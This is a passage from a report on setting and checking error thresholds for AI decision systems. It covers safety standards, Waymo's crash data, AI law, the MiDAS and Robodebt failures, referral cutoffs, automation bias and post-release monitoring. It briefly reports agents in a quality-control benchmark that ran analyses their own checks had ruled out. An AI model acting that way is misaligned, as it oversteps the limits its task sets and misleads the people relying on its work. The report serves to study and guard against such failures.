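| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

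Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 limit as a failure probability below 1 in 100,000, which is the strict end of the band. For a rarely used function, any failure probability below 1 in 10,000 meets the numerical requirement.

The required safety integrity level (SIL) depends on how much the safety function must reduce a risk. Suppose that a boiler would reach a dangerous pressure once every five years without protection, and that its owner will tolerate this once every 1,000 years (both figures are invented). The shut-off function may then fail at most once in 200 times it is needed, which requires SIL 2.

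Aviation regulators set thresholds according to the severity of the outcome. US guidance for large aircraft says that a potentially catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The target applies to each condition separately, not to the aircraft as a whole. Regulators derived it from past accidents. Serious accidents had occurred about once per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them resulted from failures in the aircraft's systems. That gave a total probability of one in 10 million per flight hour for system failures. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total equally among them.

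Testing alone can't demonstrate such low rates, as Butler and Finelli found for flight software, so engineers calculate the probability of hardware failure from data on individual components and how the design combines them. Aviation rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

Neither IEC 61508 nor aircraft software certification relies on a measured failure probability for software. At higher safety integrity levels, IEC 61508 recommends stricter development methods and requires more independent assessors. For the most critical aircraft software, developers must trace every requirement to the code and its tests, and show that each condition in a decision can affect the result on its own. A language model has no comparable written rules to trace, so this evidence is easier to produce for the software that restricts what the model can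 do.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, compares its crash rate per million miles with that of human drivers. Its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
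| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It calculates the human crash rate from police records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) describes the same matching by vehicle type, road type and location.

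The average police-reported crash involves about 1.8 vehicles. If an analyst counted crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for Waymo, a Waymo fleet as safe as human drivers would appear almost twice as dangerous. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both.

Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. This adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

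The choice of human drivers is more open to criticism. The baseline includes people who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars, so beating it does not show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for such drivers. It does cite a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent car models driven by people. The baseline also does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

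An independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller advantage, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The analysis covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower than the human rate overall, but in Austin it was higher than the human rate. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes, but they cover a longer period and only more serious outcomes, so the two results do not contradict each other.

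The average also hides differences between types of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had over the same distance, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

Waymo does not publish a separate result for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Its total is slightly below the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet with no deaths would need.

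The comparison describes cars already on the road and does not provide a threshold for releasing new software. Waymo says it uses a safety case and its own acceptance criteria to decide whether to release software. The comparison also combines many versions of the software, so a recent version could be better or worse than the average.

### Rules for automated driving

Some international rules, such as UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, set requirements that apply before release. Under that regulation, the system must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision, however good its average performance is.

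The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, 2022/1426, gives an indicative criterion of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on accidents involving existing vehicles. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. At an average of 25 miles per hour, the criterion equals one death per 250 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 750 million miles without a death to show by driving alone that it met the criterion, so manufacturers also have to rely on simulation, track tests and analysis of the design.

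### What the law asks of public bodies

The EU's AI Act classes systems that decide whether people are eligible for essential public benefits as high-risk, so it would cover the invented office's system if the office were in the EU. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life, but it sets no numerical threshold. The provider must state in the instructions for use the accuracy metrics and the levels achieved. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose.

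The Act requires a threshold but lets the provider choose it. A provider could meet its duty to declare accuracy with a single overall percentage, so an office buying the system should ask for both error rates, their confidence intervals and a description of the test cases.

Harmonised standards are meant to give providers more detail. If a provider follows one, the law presumes that its system complies with the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline for writing these standards. Under the original Act, most high-risk requirements would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefit decisions, partly because the standards were not ready. Providers should check which date is in force before they plan their tests.

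US federal rules also set no numerical threshold. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes, assess their impact and give affected people a way to appeal. They must stop using a system that does not meet the minimum requirements, unless a senior official grants a waiver. The memorandum applies to federal agencies, so a state benefits office would have to consult state law.

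### Errors discovered only after the harm

Two public systems show what can happen when nobody measures the error rate before release. In 2013, Michigan began using a computer system called MiDAS to detect unemployment benefit fraud. People it accused had to repay the benefits plus penalties of up to four times the amount, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds. The state unemployment agency later reviewed the decisions from the first two years.

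| How the agency decided | Fraud findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

About 44,000 findings were therefore wrong. Human involvement was associated with fewer errors, though the cases may have differed. A 44% error rate is still far too high for accusations of fraud.

Investigators could have revealed the problem before the agency sent any letters by checking just 50 random findings made by the computer alone. They would have expected about 42 to be wrong, which would have given a 95% interval of about 71% to 92% for the true error rate. No plausible threshold would have allowed a rate that high, so the test would not have needed a carefully justified one.

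Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple calculation instead of AI. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared welfare recipients' annual income from tax records with the income they had reported every two weeks. In many cases, it divided the annual figure evenly across the year. If someone earned A$13,000 in six months and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits for the other six, averaging would show A$500 in every two-week period, so the person would appear to have hidden income.

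In 2021, a Federal Court judge found that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them. These figures count unlawful debts, not the scheme's overall error rate, and some of the people may have owed a different amount.

To expose the faults in Robodebt, caseworkers would have had to determine each person's actual income in each two-week period, and lawyers would have had to check whether the rule was legal. Testing the software against its own rule would not have been enough. The calculation gives the same answer every time, so it would have scored perfectly on consistency. It would also have scored perfectly on accuracy if the testers had used the same averaging method to write the answer key.

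### How the sectors compare

| Case | Who sets the number | What it limits | Role of a confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Researchers, with FDA input | Average error rates across patients | Had to exceed 75% and 77.5% |
| SIL-rated functions | The standard sets the bands and a risk assessment selects one | Average failure rate of one safety function | Calculation and design evidence replace a full test |
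| Aircraft systems | Regulators | Average probability of each catastrophic condition | Calculation and design evidence replace a full test |
| Waymo's comparison | No release threshold; human drivers are the baseline | Average crash rate per mile | 95% intervals, calculated after release |
| EU high-risk AI | Provider | Whatever the chosen metric measures | Article 15 does not require one |

Most of these thresholds, even the one-in-a-billion target, limit an average. Protection against a worst case comes from separate rules, such as the ban on single failures that can cause a catastrophe, the duty to prevent foreseeable collisions, and the hypothetical office's restriction on which records the system can open.

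The invented office can use the methods but not the figures. The IDx-DR trial is a good model for setting limits on both kinds of error in advance, using an independent answer key and comparing a lower confidence bound with the limit. But its 85% target for sensitivity would allow the office to refuse 15% of eligible applicants, or 5,400 people a year. Eye disease missed at one screening may be found at the next, while a wrongly refused household has to manage without the money in the meantime.

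## Referring doubtful cases to people

An AI system that misses a threshold across all its cases may still meet it on the cases it is likely to get right, if it refers the rest to people. IDx-DR did a simple version of this by giving no result for patients whose photographs were too poor to assess. An organisation that relies on referral has to show that the system refers the right cases and that people then decide them correctly.

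### Coverage and selective error

Coverage is the share of cases the system decides itself, or 100% minus the referral rate. Selective error is the share of those decided cases that it gets wrong.

The invented office's system B wrongly refuses 3% of eligible applicants, twice the limit of 1.5%. Suppose B gives a confidence score with each decision, and the office refers an application to a person whenever the score is below a chosen cutoff.

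| Confidence cutoff | Coverage | Referred a year | Selective error | Wrong refusals among eligible applications decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| 80% | 95% | 2,000 | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 88% | 4,800 | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 95% | 78% | 8,800 | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 52% | 19,200 | 0.4% | 0.3% |

(All figures are invented.)

B meets the limit on the applications it decides once the cutoff reaches 90%. Each further improvement takes more staff time. The first 2,000 referrals remove 510 errors from the system's own decisions, about one for every four. Raising the cutoff from 95% to 99% removes one error for every 47 additional referrals.

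The office should also calculate coverage and selective error for each group of applicants. A cutoff that halves the overall error rate may barely reduce errors for the self-employed, or may send most of them to a slower queue.

### Why a calibrated system can miss its own errors

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a calibrated system is right on 90% of the decisions to which it gives 90% confidence. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right decisions than to wrong ones. Testers usually measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random would score 0.5, and perfect separation would score 1. System B scores about 0.85.

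Suppose a system is right 96.3% of the time and reports 96.3% confidence in every decision. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which decisions are wrong. Any confidence cutoff would refer either every case to a person or none.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. If a system halved all its confidence figures, they would be badly calibrated but would still rank its decisions in the same order, so the organisation could still find a good cutoff by checking error rates on labelled cases. Referral therefore depends mainly on discrimination, unless the organisation sets its cutoff directly from the stated confidence without testing it.

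Calibration has improved more than discrimination, which is the more useful of the two. In the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, recent models, especially Claude models, were better calibrated, but discrimination did not improve on GAIA, the general-assistant test. Both were modestly worse on GAIA's harder tasks, where referral would be most valuable, though this varied between models.

### Choosing a cutoff with a guarantee

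The invented table gives true rates, which a real office would have to estimate. It can do so in four steps.

1. Draw two separate random samples of applications and have experts establish the right answers.
2. Run the system on the first sample, calculate the error rate at each possible cutoff and choose one.
3. Fix that cutoff and run the system on the second sample.
4. Count the wrong refusals among the eligible applications it decided, and calculate the upper end of a one-sided binomial interval. The cutoff passes if that figure is below 1.5%.

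The second sample is necessary because the cutoff that looks best on the first does so partly by chance. Alternatively, the office can list the cutoffs from strictest to loosest before looking at the second sample, test them on it in that order and stop at the first failure. It can then use the last cutoff that passed, and it doesn't need to correct for the number of tests.

Only the applications that the system decides count towards the sample size for this bound. A referred application provides no evidence about the error rate among decided ones. The number of cases to draw is therefore

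cases needed = decided cases needed / coverage.

The cutoff also affects how many decided cases the office needs for the test. At a cutoff of 90%, B's true wrong-refusal rate of 1.2% is so close to the limit that the test would need about 9,450 eligible applications decided by the system for an 80% chance of passing. At 95%, where the true rate is 0.7%, it would need about 1,140, with no more than 10 wrong refusals allowed. The test is much smaller at the stricter cutoff, but the system refers 4,000 more applications every year.

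At the 95% cutoff, B decides about 81% of eligible applications, so the office needs about 1,415 eligible applications to get 1,140 decided ones. It can save money by running the system before paying for expert answers, because calculating this bound doesn't require answers for the applications the system refers. However, the office will need those answers later to test the staff who handle referrals.

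Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues set out in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), chooses a cutoff from a single labelled sample. For each case, the tester records a loss of 1 if the system decides it wrongly, and 0 if the system decides it correctly or refers it. With *n* labelled cases and a limit of α, the tester picks the loosest cutoff for which

(total loss + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

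With 999 eligible applications and a limit of 1%, for example, the office would pick the loosest cutoff at which the system wrongly refuses no more than nine. The probability that it wrongly refuses the next eligible applicant is then at most 1%. This holds even if the system's confidence is badly calibrated, although a system that is poor at telling eligible applicants from ineligible ones will refer nearly every case to people.

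This guarantee is weaker than the binomial bound in two ways. It is an average over many possible labelled samples, so the cutoff chosen from any one sample may give an error rate above the limit. It also covers wrong refusals as a share of all eligible applications, including referred ones, rather than selective error. This is because the method requires a loss that never rises as the cutoff becomes stricter, and selective error can rise if a stricter cutoff refers mostly correct decisions. Both approaches assume that future applications resemble the labelled ones.

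### Whether current models know when to stop

Many systems have no adjustable cutoff and rely on the model to decline when it is unsure. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures this with factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining scores zero. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only partly.

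In late 2026, this rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, but 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the firm's November article on that model. The rate can change sharply between releases. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

The hallucination rate leaves out every question the model got right, so it differs from the share of answers that are wrong. The published scores can be used to roughly estimate coverage and selective error for two models. The next table adds two older OpenAI models from a Google DeepMind test of factual recall, described in The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*.

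| Test | Model | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | Gemini 4 Carbon | about 63% | about 7% |
| AA-Omniscience | Claude Fable 5.1 | about 90% | about 24% |
| FACTS | GPT-5 | 87% | 36% |
| FACTS | o3 | 98% | 42% |

(The AA-Omniscience rows treat partial answers as declined.)

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon (68% against about 59%), but it also gave nearly five times as many wrong answers. Carbon is the better choice if someone can look up the answers to questions the model declines. Both tests measure recall of obscure facts, so they are only indirect evidence about a system that reads forms and applies written rules.

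*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 97 tasks in industrial quality control, in which an agent analyses data in stages and each stage depends on an earlier check. For instance, if a measuring gauge proves too inaccurate, any later analysis of its readings is invalid, and the agent should stop or take another route. The benchmark included paired versions of the same step, with different data, so that the agent should continue in one version but not in the other.

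The models acted correctly 92% of the time when they should have continued, but only 19% of the time when they should have stopped or diverted. No model got both versions right at more than seven of the 40 paired steps. In 174 of the 548 failures to stop or divert, the agent calculated the failing result correctly but ran the forbidden analysis anyway.

The scoring is strict, because it counts a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Quality-control experts who read a sample of the reports judged 50% of the decisions to stop or divert correct, compared with 17% under the strict rule, and 75% of the decisions to continue correct, compared with 90%. The models are therefore still less accurate on decisions to stop or divert than on decisions to continue, but by much less than in the headline figures.

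Telling the models that they could stop had mixed effects. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% when it should have stopped or diverted, but fell from 82% to 67% when it should have continued. The other 12 models stayed below 50% when they should have stopped or diverted. In a smaller experiment, stating the rules for when to stop raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on these decisions to 44% with almost no loss on other decisions, but the same text cut GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on continuing by 42 percentage points. On 16 biology tasks with detailed instructions, three OpenAI models stopped correctly in 62 of 72 cases, although those tasks also differed in other ways.

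An organisation should therefore test its referral instructions on cases the system should decide as well as on cases it should refer. Where possible, it should also have ordinary software, rather than the model, determine which cases to refer. In the invented office, this software could compare the confidence with the cutoff and send the application to staff if the confidence was too low.

### Whether people catch what the system refers

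Rabanser and colleagues describe a person who approves an AI system's output before it takes effect as a "reliability backstop". The backstop works only if the person notices the errors. Pan and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, among the human causes of AI failures. Experiments have found large effects from this bias.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. The least experienced radiologists were right on about 80% of scans when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

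*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) found a smaller effect among 457 clinicians. The clinicians diagnosed 73% of cases correctly on their own, and their accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Showing them an explanation of each prediction did not significantly help.

People can also make the opposite mistake. In the trial that Sánchez describes, physicians who could use GPT-4 scored well below the model alone, so they must have failed to benefit from many of its right answers. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help where people were better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI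 was better. This is encouraging for referral, which is meant to send people the cases that the AI handles badly. But referred cases are often hard for people as well, so an organisation can't assume that its staff will be as accurate on them as on ordinary cases.

The organisation has to measure the two together, because the error rate of the whole process is

coverage × selective error + (1 − coverage) × staff error on referred cases.

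At the 95% cutoff, system B would wrongly refuse 203 eligible applicants a year and refer 7,000 to staff. The 1.5% limit allows 540 wrong refusals in total, which leaves 337 for the staff. If B had decided the 7,000 itself, it would have wrongly refused 877 of them. If staff saw B's suggested decisions, followed half of the wrong refusals and made no other mistakes, the total would be about 640, which is over the limit. If staff instead wrongly refused 2% of the referred applicants, as the clerks do on ordinary cases, the total would be 343, which is within the limit.

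To find out which is closer to the truth, the office should pass the referred test applications to staff during their normal work, with the same screens, time and suggestions they would have in real use. For a claim about the whole process, every eligible application counts towards the sample size, whether the system or staff decided it. If staff wrongly refused 2% of referred applicants, the office would need about 2,650 eligible applications for an 80% chance of showing that the combined rate of wrong refusals is below 1.5%.

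Testers can also compare ways of presenting a referral. For example, staff could record their own decision before they see the system's, which should reduce automation bias but takes longer and may lose some useful suggestions.

The office could also let B issue only approvals and refer every refusal to staff, whatever B's confidence. B refuses 4,680 applications a year, so this would create about half as many referrals as the 95% cutoff. Staff would have to overturn at least half of B's 1,080 wrong refusals to keep the process within the limit, and they would know that B had recommended refusal in every case they saw. In Michigan, 44% of the fraud findings with some human involvement were still wrong.

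## Keeping the evidence valid after release

After release, an organisation needs to know when to test again and how to check live decisions in the meantime. Suppose the invented benefits office has chosen system C, which wrongly refuses 1% of eligible applicants, after it met every limit in the office's rule.

### What makes a test result expire

A change to the model, instructions, tools or legal rules can make a test result out of date. If the government raised the income limit, some of the office's answer keys would become wrong. A change in who applies can also make the result out of date, even if the system stays the same. If a large factory closed, thousands of people with severance pay might apply, and the test might contain no cases like theirs.

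An AI system can change without the buyer's knowledge. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, got worse for some users in March and April 2026, although its name stayed the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to a lower default setting for reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning, and a new instruction to keep its messages short. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal tests. Engineers withdrew it four days after release, when one test in a broader set showed a 3% drop. Developers who used the models directly were unaffected, so a test of the model alone would have missed all three problems.

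According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a routing error in August 2025 sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to wrongly configured servers, and a later change raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message misrouted. The company's tests did not detect the decline in response quality, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes.

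In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 model services for unannounced changes over more than four months. Every hour they sent each service the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply, then compared the averages from successive 24-hour periods. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 services, but none at OpenAI's 19 services. The providers that replied to the researchers' questions would not give details, so nobody outside the companies knows how many of the changes affected the quality of answers.

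This check costs about $0.14 a year per service, so a buyer could use it to decide when to run a fuller test. However, only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned the probabilities it requires. Software that monitors crashes and slow responses cannot replace this check, because a changed model still returns normal-looking answers. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) gives a detection time of 24 hours to several weeks for such changes.

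### Retesting in proportion to the change

The invented office can retest cheaply because it spent most of its first test's budget on establishing the right answers. Rerunning every scenario in its rule would take about 13,000 runs and cost about $13,000, compared with $244,000 for the answers. The office can reuse the scenarios as long as the engineers have not seen them.

| Change | Tests before release | Evidence the office can keep |
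|---|---|---|
| Layout of a letter that ordinary software fills in | A check of the letters | All results on decisions |
| Wording of the instructions | All existing scenarios and past failures | Right answers, clerks' error rates, tests of the database restriction |
| New model version | The same, plus a new measurement of the grader's errors and a staged release | The same |
| New tool or data source | All existing scenarios, new ones that use the tool, and attempts to bypass the restriction | Right answers, clerks' error rates |
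| New income limit | All existing scenarios, with new answers where the limit matters, and new cases close to the limit | Right answers that the limit does not affect |
| Different mix of applicants | New scenarios for any unfamiliar kind of applicant | Error rates for familiar groups, reweighted to the new mix |

Even a one-line change to the system's instructions calls for rerunning the full set of test scenarios. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's instructions.

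*AI Assurance* (2026) treats changing the model and instructions at the same time as the riskiest kind of change, and recommends testing each change separately before testing both together. The combined test is necessary because changes can interact. For example, Anthropic found that its instruction about short messages did harm when combined with other instruction changes.

As after a repair, the count of household applications without a disclosure starts again from zero for each new version.

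### Releasing the system in stages

A test can miss problems that appear only with live data and real applicants, so the office should release the system gradually and decide in advance what would make it stop the rollout. Rabanser and colleagues cite several agents that seemed capable in internal assessments but failed in use, including a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice.

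| Stage | Whose decision takes effect | Length | Stop at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | The clerks' | One month, about 3,000 eligible applications | Any attempted disclosure, or 45 wrong refusals |
| Small share | The system's, after an expert check | Three months, about 450 eligible applications | Any attempted disclosure, or 10 wrong refusals |
| Full use | The system's | Indefinite | Any disclosure, or an alarm from the monthly audits |

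(All figures are invented.)

During parallel running, the system decides every new application, but its decisions have no effect. Experts then read the cases where the system and the clerks disagreed. If the system's errors were unrelated to the clerks', they would disagree on about 200 of the month's 3,300 applications, which would cost about $8,000 to check. Checking only the disagreements would miss about 15 applications that both got wrong, so the experts should also read a random sample of the agreements. Parallel running can't show how applicants respond to the system's letters, because nobody receives them.

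In the second stage, the system handles 5% of applications, which must be chosen at random because staff might otherwise send it the easy ones. Pan and colleagues advise keeping human confirmation for irreversible actions until real use has shown that the controls work, so an expert checks each decision before it takes effect.

A system that wrongly refuses 1% of eligible applicants would reach the limit of 10 wrong refusals about 2% of the time, while one that wrongly refuses 3% would reach it about 87% of the time. The office can stop at the tenth wrong refusal without increasing the risk of a false alarm, because it fixed the limit and the number of applications in advance.

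A small release reveals only fairly common problems. A fault as rare as Anthropic's routing error, which at first affected 0.8% of cases, would affect about four of the 500 applications in this stage. Anthropic had also released changes to small groups first. The office should therefore keep enough clerks to take the work back during full use.

### Auditing random decisions

Once the system decides every application, experts can audit a random sample each month. The formula for a test with no failures also gives the chance that the sample will include a given type of error. If the hypothetical office audits 300 decisions a month, it has a 95% chance of seeing at least one error of a type that occurs in 1% of cases, but only a 26% chance if the error occurs in 1 in 1,000. Over a year of audits, the chance of seeing the rarer error rises to 97%. At $40 a decision, the audits cost $12,000 a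 month.

The office can learn more about wrong refusals for the same money by auditing equal numbers of refusals and approvals. System C refuses about 270 applications a month, about 30 of them wrongly. A random sample of 300 decisions would include about three of those 30. A sample of 150 refusals and 150 approvals would include about 17, and the office could reweight the two groups to estimate the overall error rates.

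Software should choose the audit sample after the system has made its decisions, so that nobody can treat audited cases differently. As in the original test, experts should decide each case before they see the system's decision. If a machine judge grades every decision, experts can audit cases with uncertain grades more often. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) shows how to correct for this uneven sampling, provided the organisation records each case's probability of selection.

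### Why complaints and appeals miss errors

Complaints and appeals cost less than audits, but they undercount errors. People the office wrongly approves have no reason to complain, and people whose records it discloses may never find out. People it wrongly refuses may trust the decision or lack the time to challenge it. If only 10% of system C's 360 wrong refusals a year led to successful appeals, the office would count 36 and might conclude that it wrongly refuses 0.1% of eligible applicants instead of 1%. The number of appeals can also change just because the office rewrote its refusal letter.

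Complaints still help reveal new kinds of error. In both of Anthropic's cases, users reported problems that the company's tests had missed, although the first reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation. One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away (InfoQ, 2026).

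The office can also watch figures that don't depend on knowing the right answer, such as the weekly share of applications refused. These figures also change for harmless reasons, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that such changes should not trigger costly interventions. A rise in refusals from 8% to 10% would justify an extra audit, but not immediately handing decisions back to the clerks.

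### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

An ordinary 95% interval is reliable only for a single check at a sample size fixed in advance. If the office recalculates it every month using all the data so far, the risk of a misleading result rises with each check.

*Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes McPherson's calculations for medical trials. Checking the results ten times raises the risk of a false finding from 5% to nearly 20%. This is less than the 40% risk from ten independent tests, because each check reuses the earlier results. Requiring a p-value below 1.07% at each of the ten checks brings the overall risk back to 5%. This correction works for a trial with a planned number of checks, but the office will keep auditing for as long as it uses the system.

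### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each check, with at least a 95% chance that they all contain the true rate. The office can therefore check as often as it likes and stop at any time. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) gives a method that the office can apply to its random audits in four steps.

1. Count the wrong refusals, *e*, and the correct decisions, *s*, among all eligible applications audited since release.
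2. Take the beta distribution with parameters 1 + *e* and 1 + *s*, as for a Bayesian interval.
3. Keep every possible wrong-refusal rate at which the height of that curve is more than 1/20.
4. Report the lowest and highest rates kept, and repeat after the next audit.

Before any audits, the curve has a height of 1 everywhere. At the true rate, the starting height divided by the current height behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game that begins with $1. The gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, so the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever falling outside the interval.

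Suppose that after a year the invented office has audited 3,240 eligible applications and found 32 wrong refusals. The ordinary interval for the rate of wrong refusals runs from 0.7% to 1.4%, and the confidence sequence runs from 0.4% to 1.9%. If the office has been checking every month, it can't yet conclude that the rate is below the 1.5% limit, because the confidence sequence extends above it. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) describes a version of the confidence sequence that stays less than twice as wide as the ordinary interval over a very large range of sample sizes.

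*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses a simpler method, which divides the 5% risk among the checks. Check number *j* gets 6/(π²j²) of the 5%, so the first gets 3.0%, the second 0.76% and the third 0.34%. The total never exceeds 5%, however many checks there are. At each check, the office calculates an exact interval at the corresponding confidence level. *RiLACS* (2021) applies confidence sequences to election audits, in which officials check ballots until the evidence is strong enough to stop.

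A running total is slow to reveal a recent change. If system C's wrong-refusal rate jumped to 3% after that first year, another month of audits would raise the overall figure only from 1.0% to about 1.1%.

### Cumulative-sum charts

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart detects such changes faster. Hospitals use these charts to monitor surgeons, according to *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*. The chart tracks a score that rises after each failure and falls slightly after each success. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* gives the formula

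Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Wₜ),

where Wₜ is ln(p₁/p₀) after a failure and ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) after a success. Here p₀ is the normal failure rate and p₁ is the smallest rate that the organisation considers unacceptable.

If the invented office sets p₀ at 1% and p₁ at 3%, each wrong refusal adds 1.10 to the score and each correct decision on an eligible application subtracts 0.02. The score never falls below zero. *Debate* explains that this prevents a long run of good results from hiding a later decline. The office investigates when the score reaches an alarm level, which it must choose in advance.

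| Alarm level | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a rise to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4,300 audited applications (16 months) | 220 applications (under a month) |
| 5 | 21,000 (6.5 years) | 330 (about five weeks) |
| 8 | 430,000 (over 130 years) | 560 (about nine weeks) |

(These approximate figures assume 270 randomly chosen eligible applications a month.)

A level of 5 seems reasonable for the office, since a false alarm every six or seven years leads to little more than an extra audit. Where a false alarm would do more damage, an organisation can choose a higher level. *CGR-CUSUM*, a study of hospital monitoring, used simulations to find levels that gave a 5% chance of a false alarm over six years. In the invented office, a level of 8 would come close to that chance.

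An alarm is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the system has changed. The office should audit a fresh sample and look for recent changes to the system or its applicants. If the higher rate persists, the office should return refusals to the clerks. The office needs both the chart, to detect a change, and the confidence sequence, to estimate the average rate since release.

### Why incident counts need a denominator

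A count of incidents shows how reliable a system is only if the organisation also records how much the system was used. When the invented office expands system C from 5% of applications to all of them, its wrong refusals will rise from about 1.5 a month to 30, even though its error rate is unchanged. If the office then doubles the number of audits, it will find about twice as many errors. It should therefore divide the errors found in audits by the number of eligible applications audited.

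For the same reason, Pan and colleagues use published accounts of AI incidents to classify causes but not to estimate failure rates. They suggest measuring an agent's use in hours of work or tool calls, much as Waymo counts miles.

Even a rate can mislead if incidents come in clusters. Pan and colleagues estimated monthly trends in disengagements per mile for driverless test cars in California. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied more than they would if disengagements were independent. After allowing for this extra variation, they could no longer distinguish the trend from zero. The declines at two other companies, Cruise (7% a month) and Pony AI (14%), remained statistically significant.
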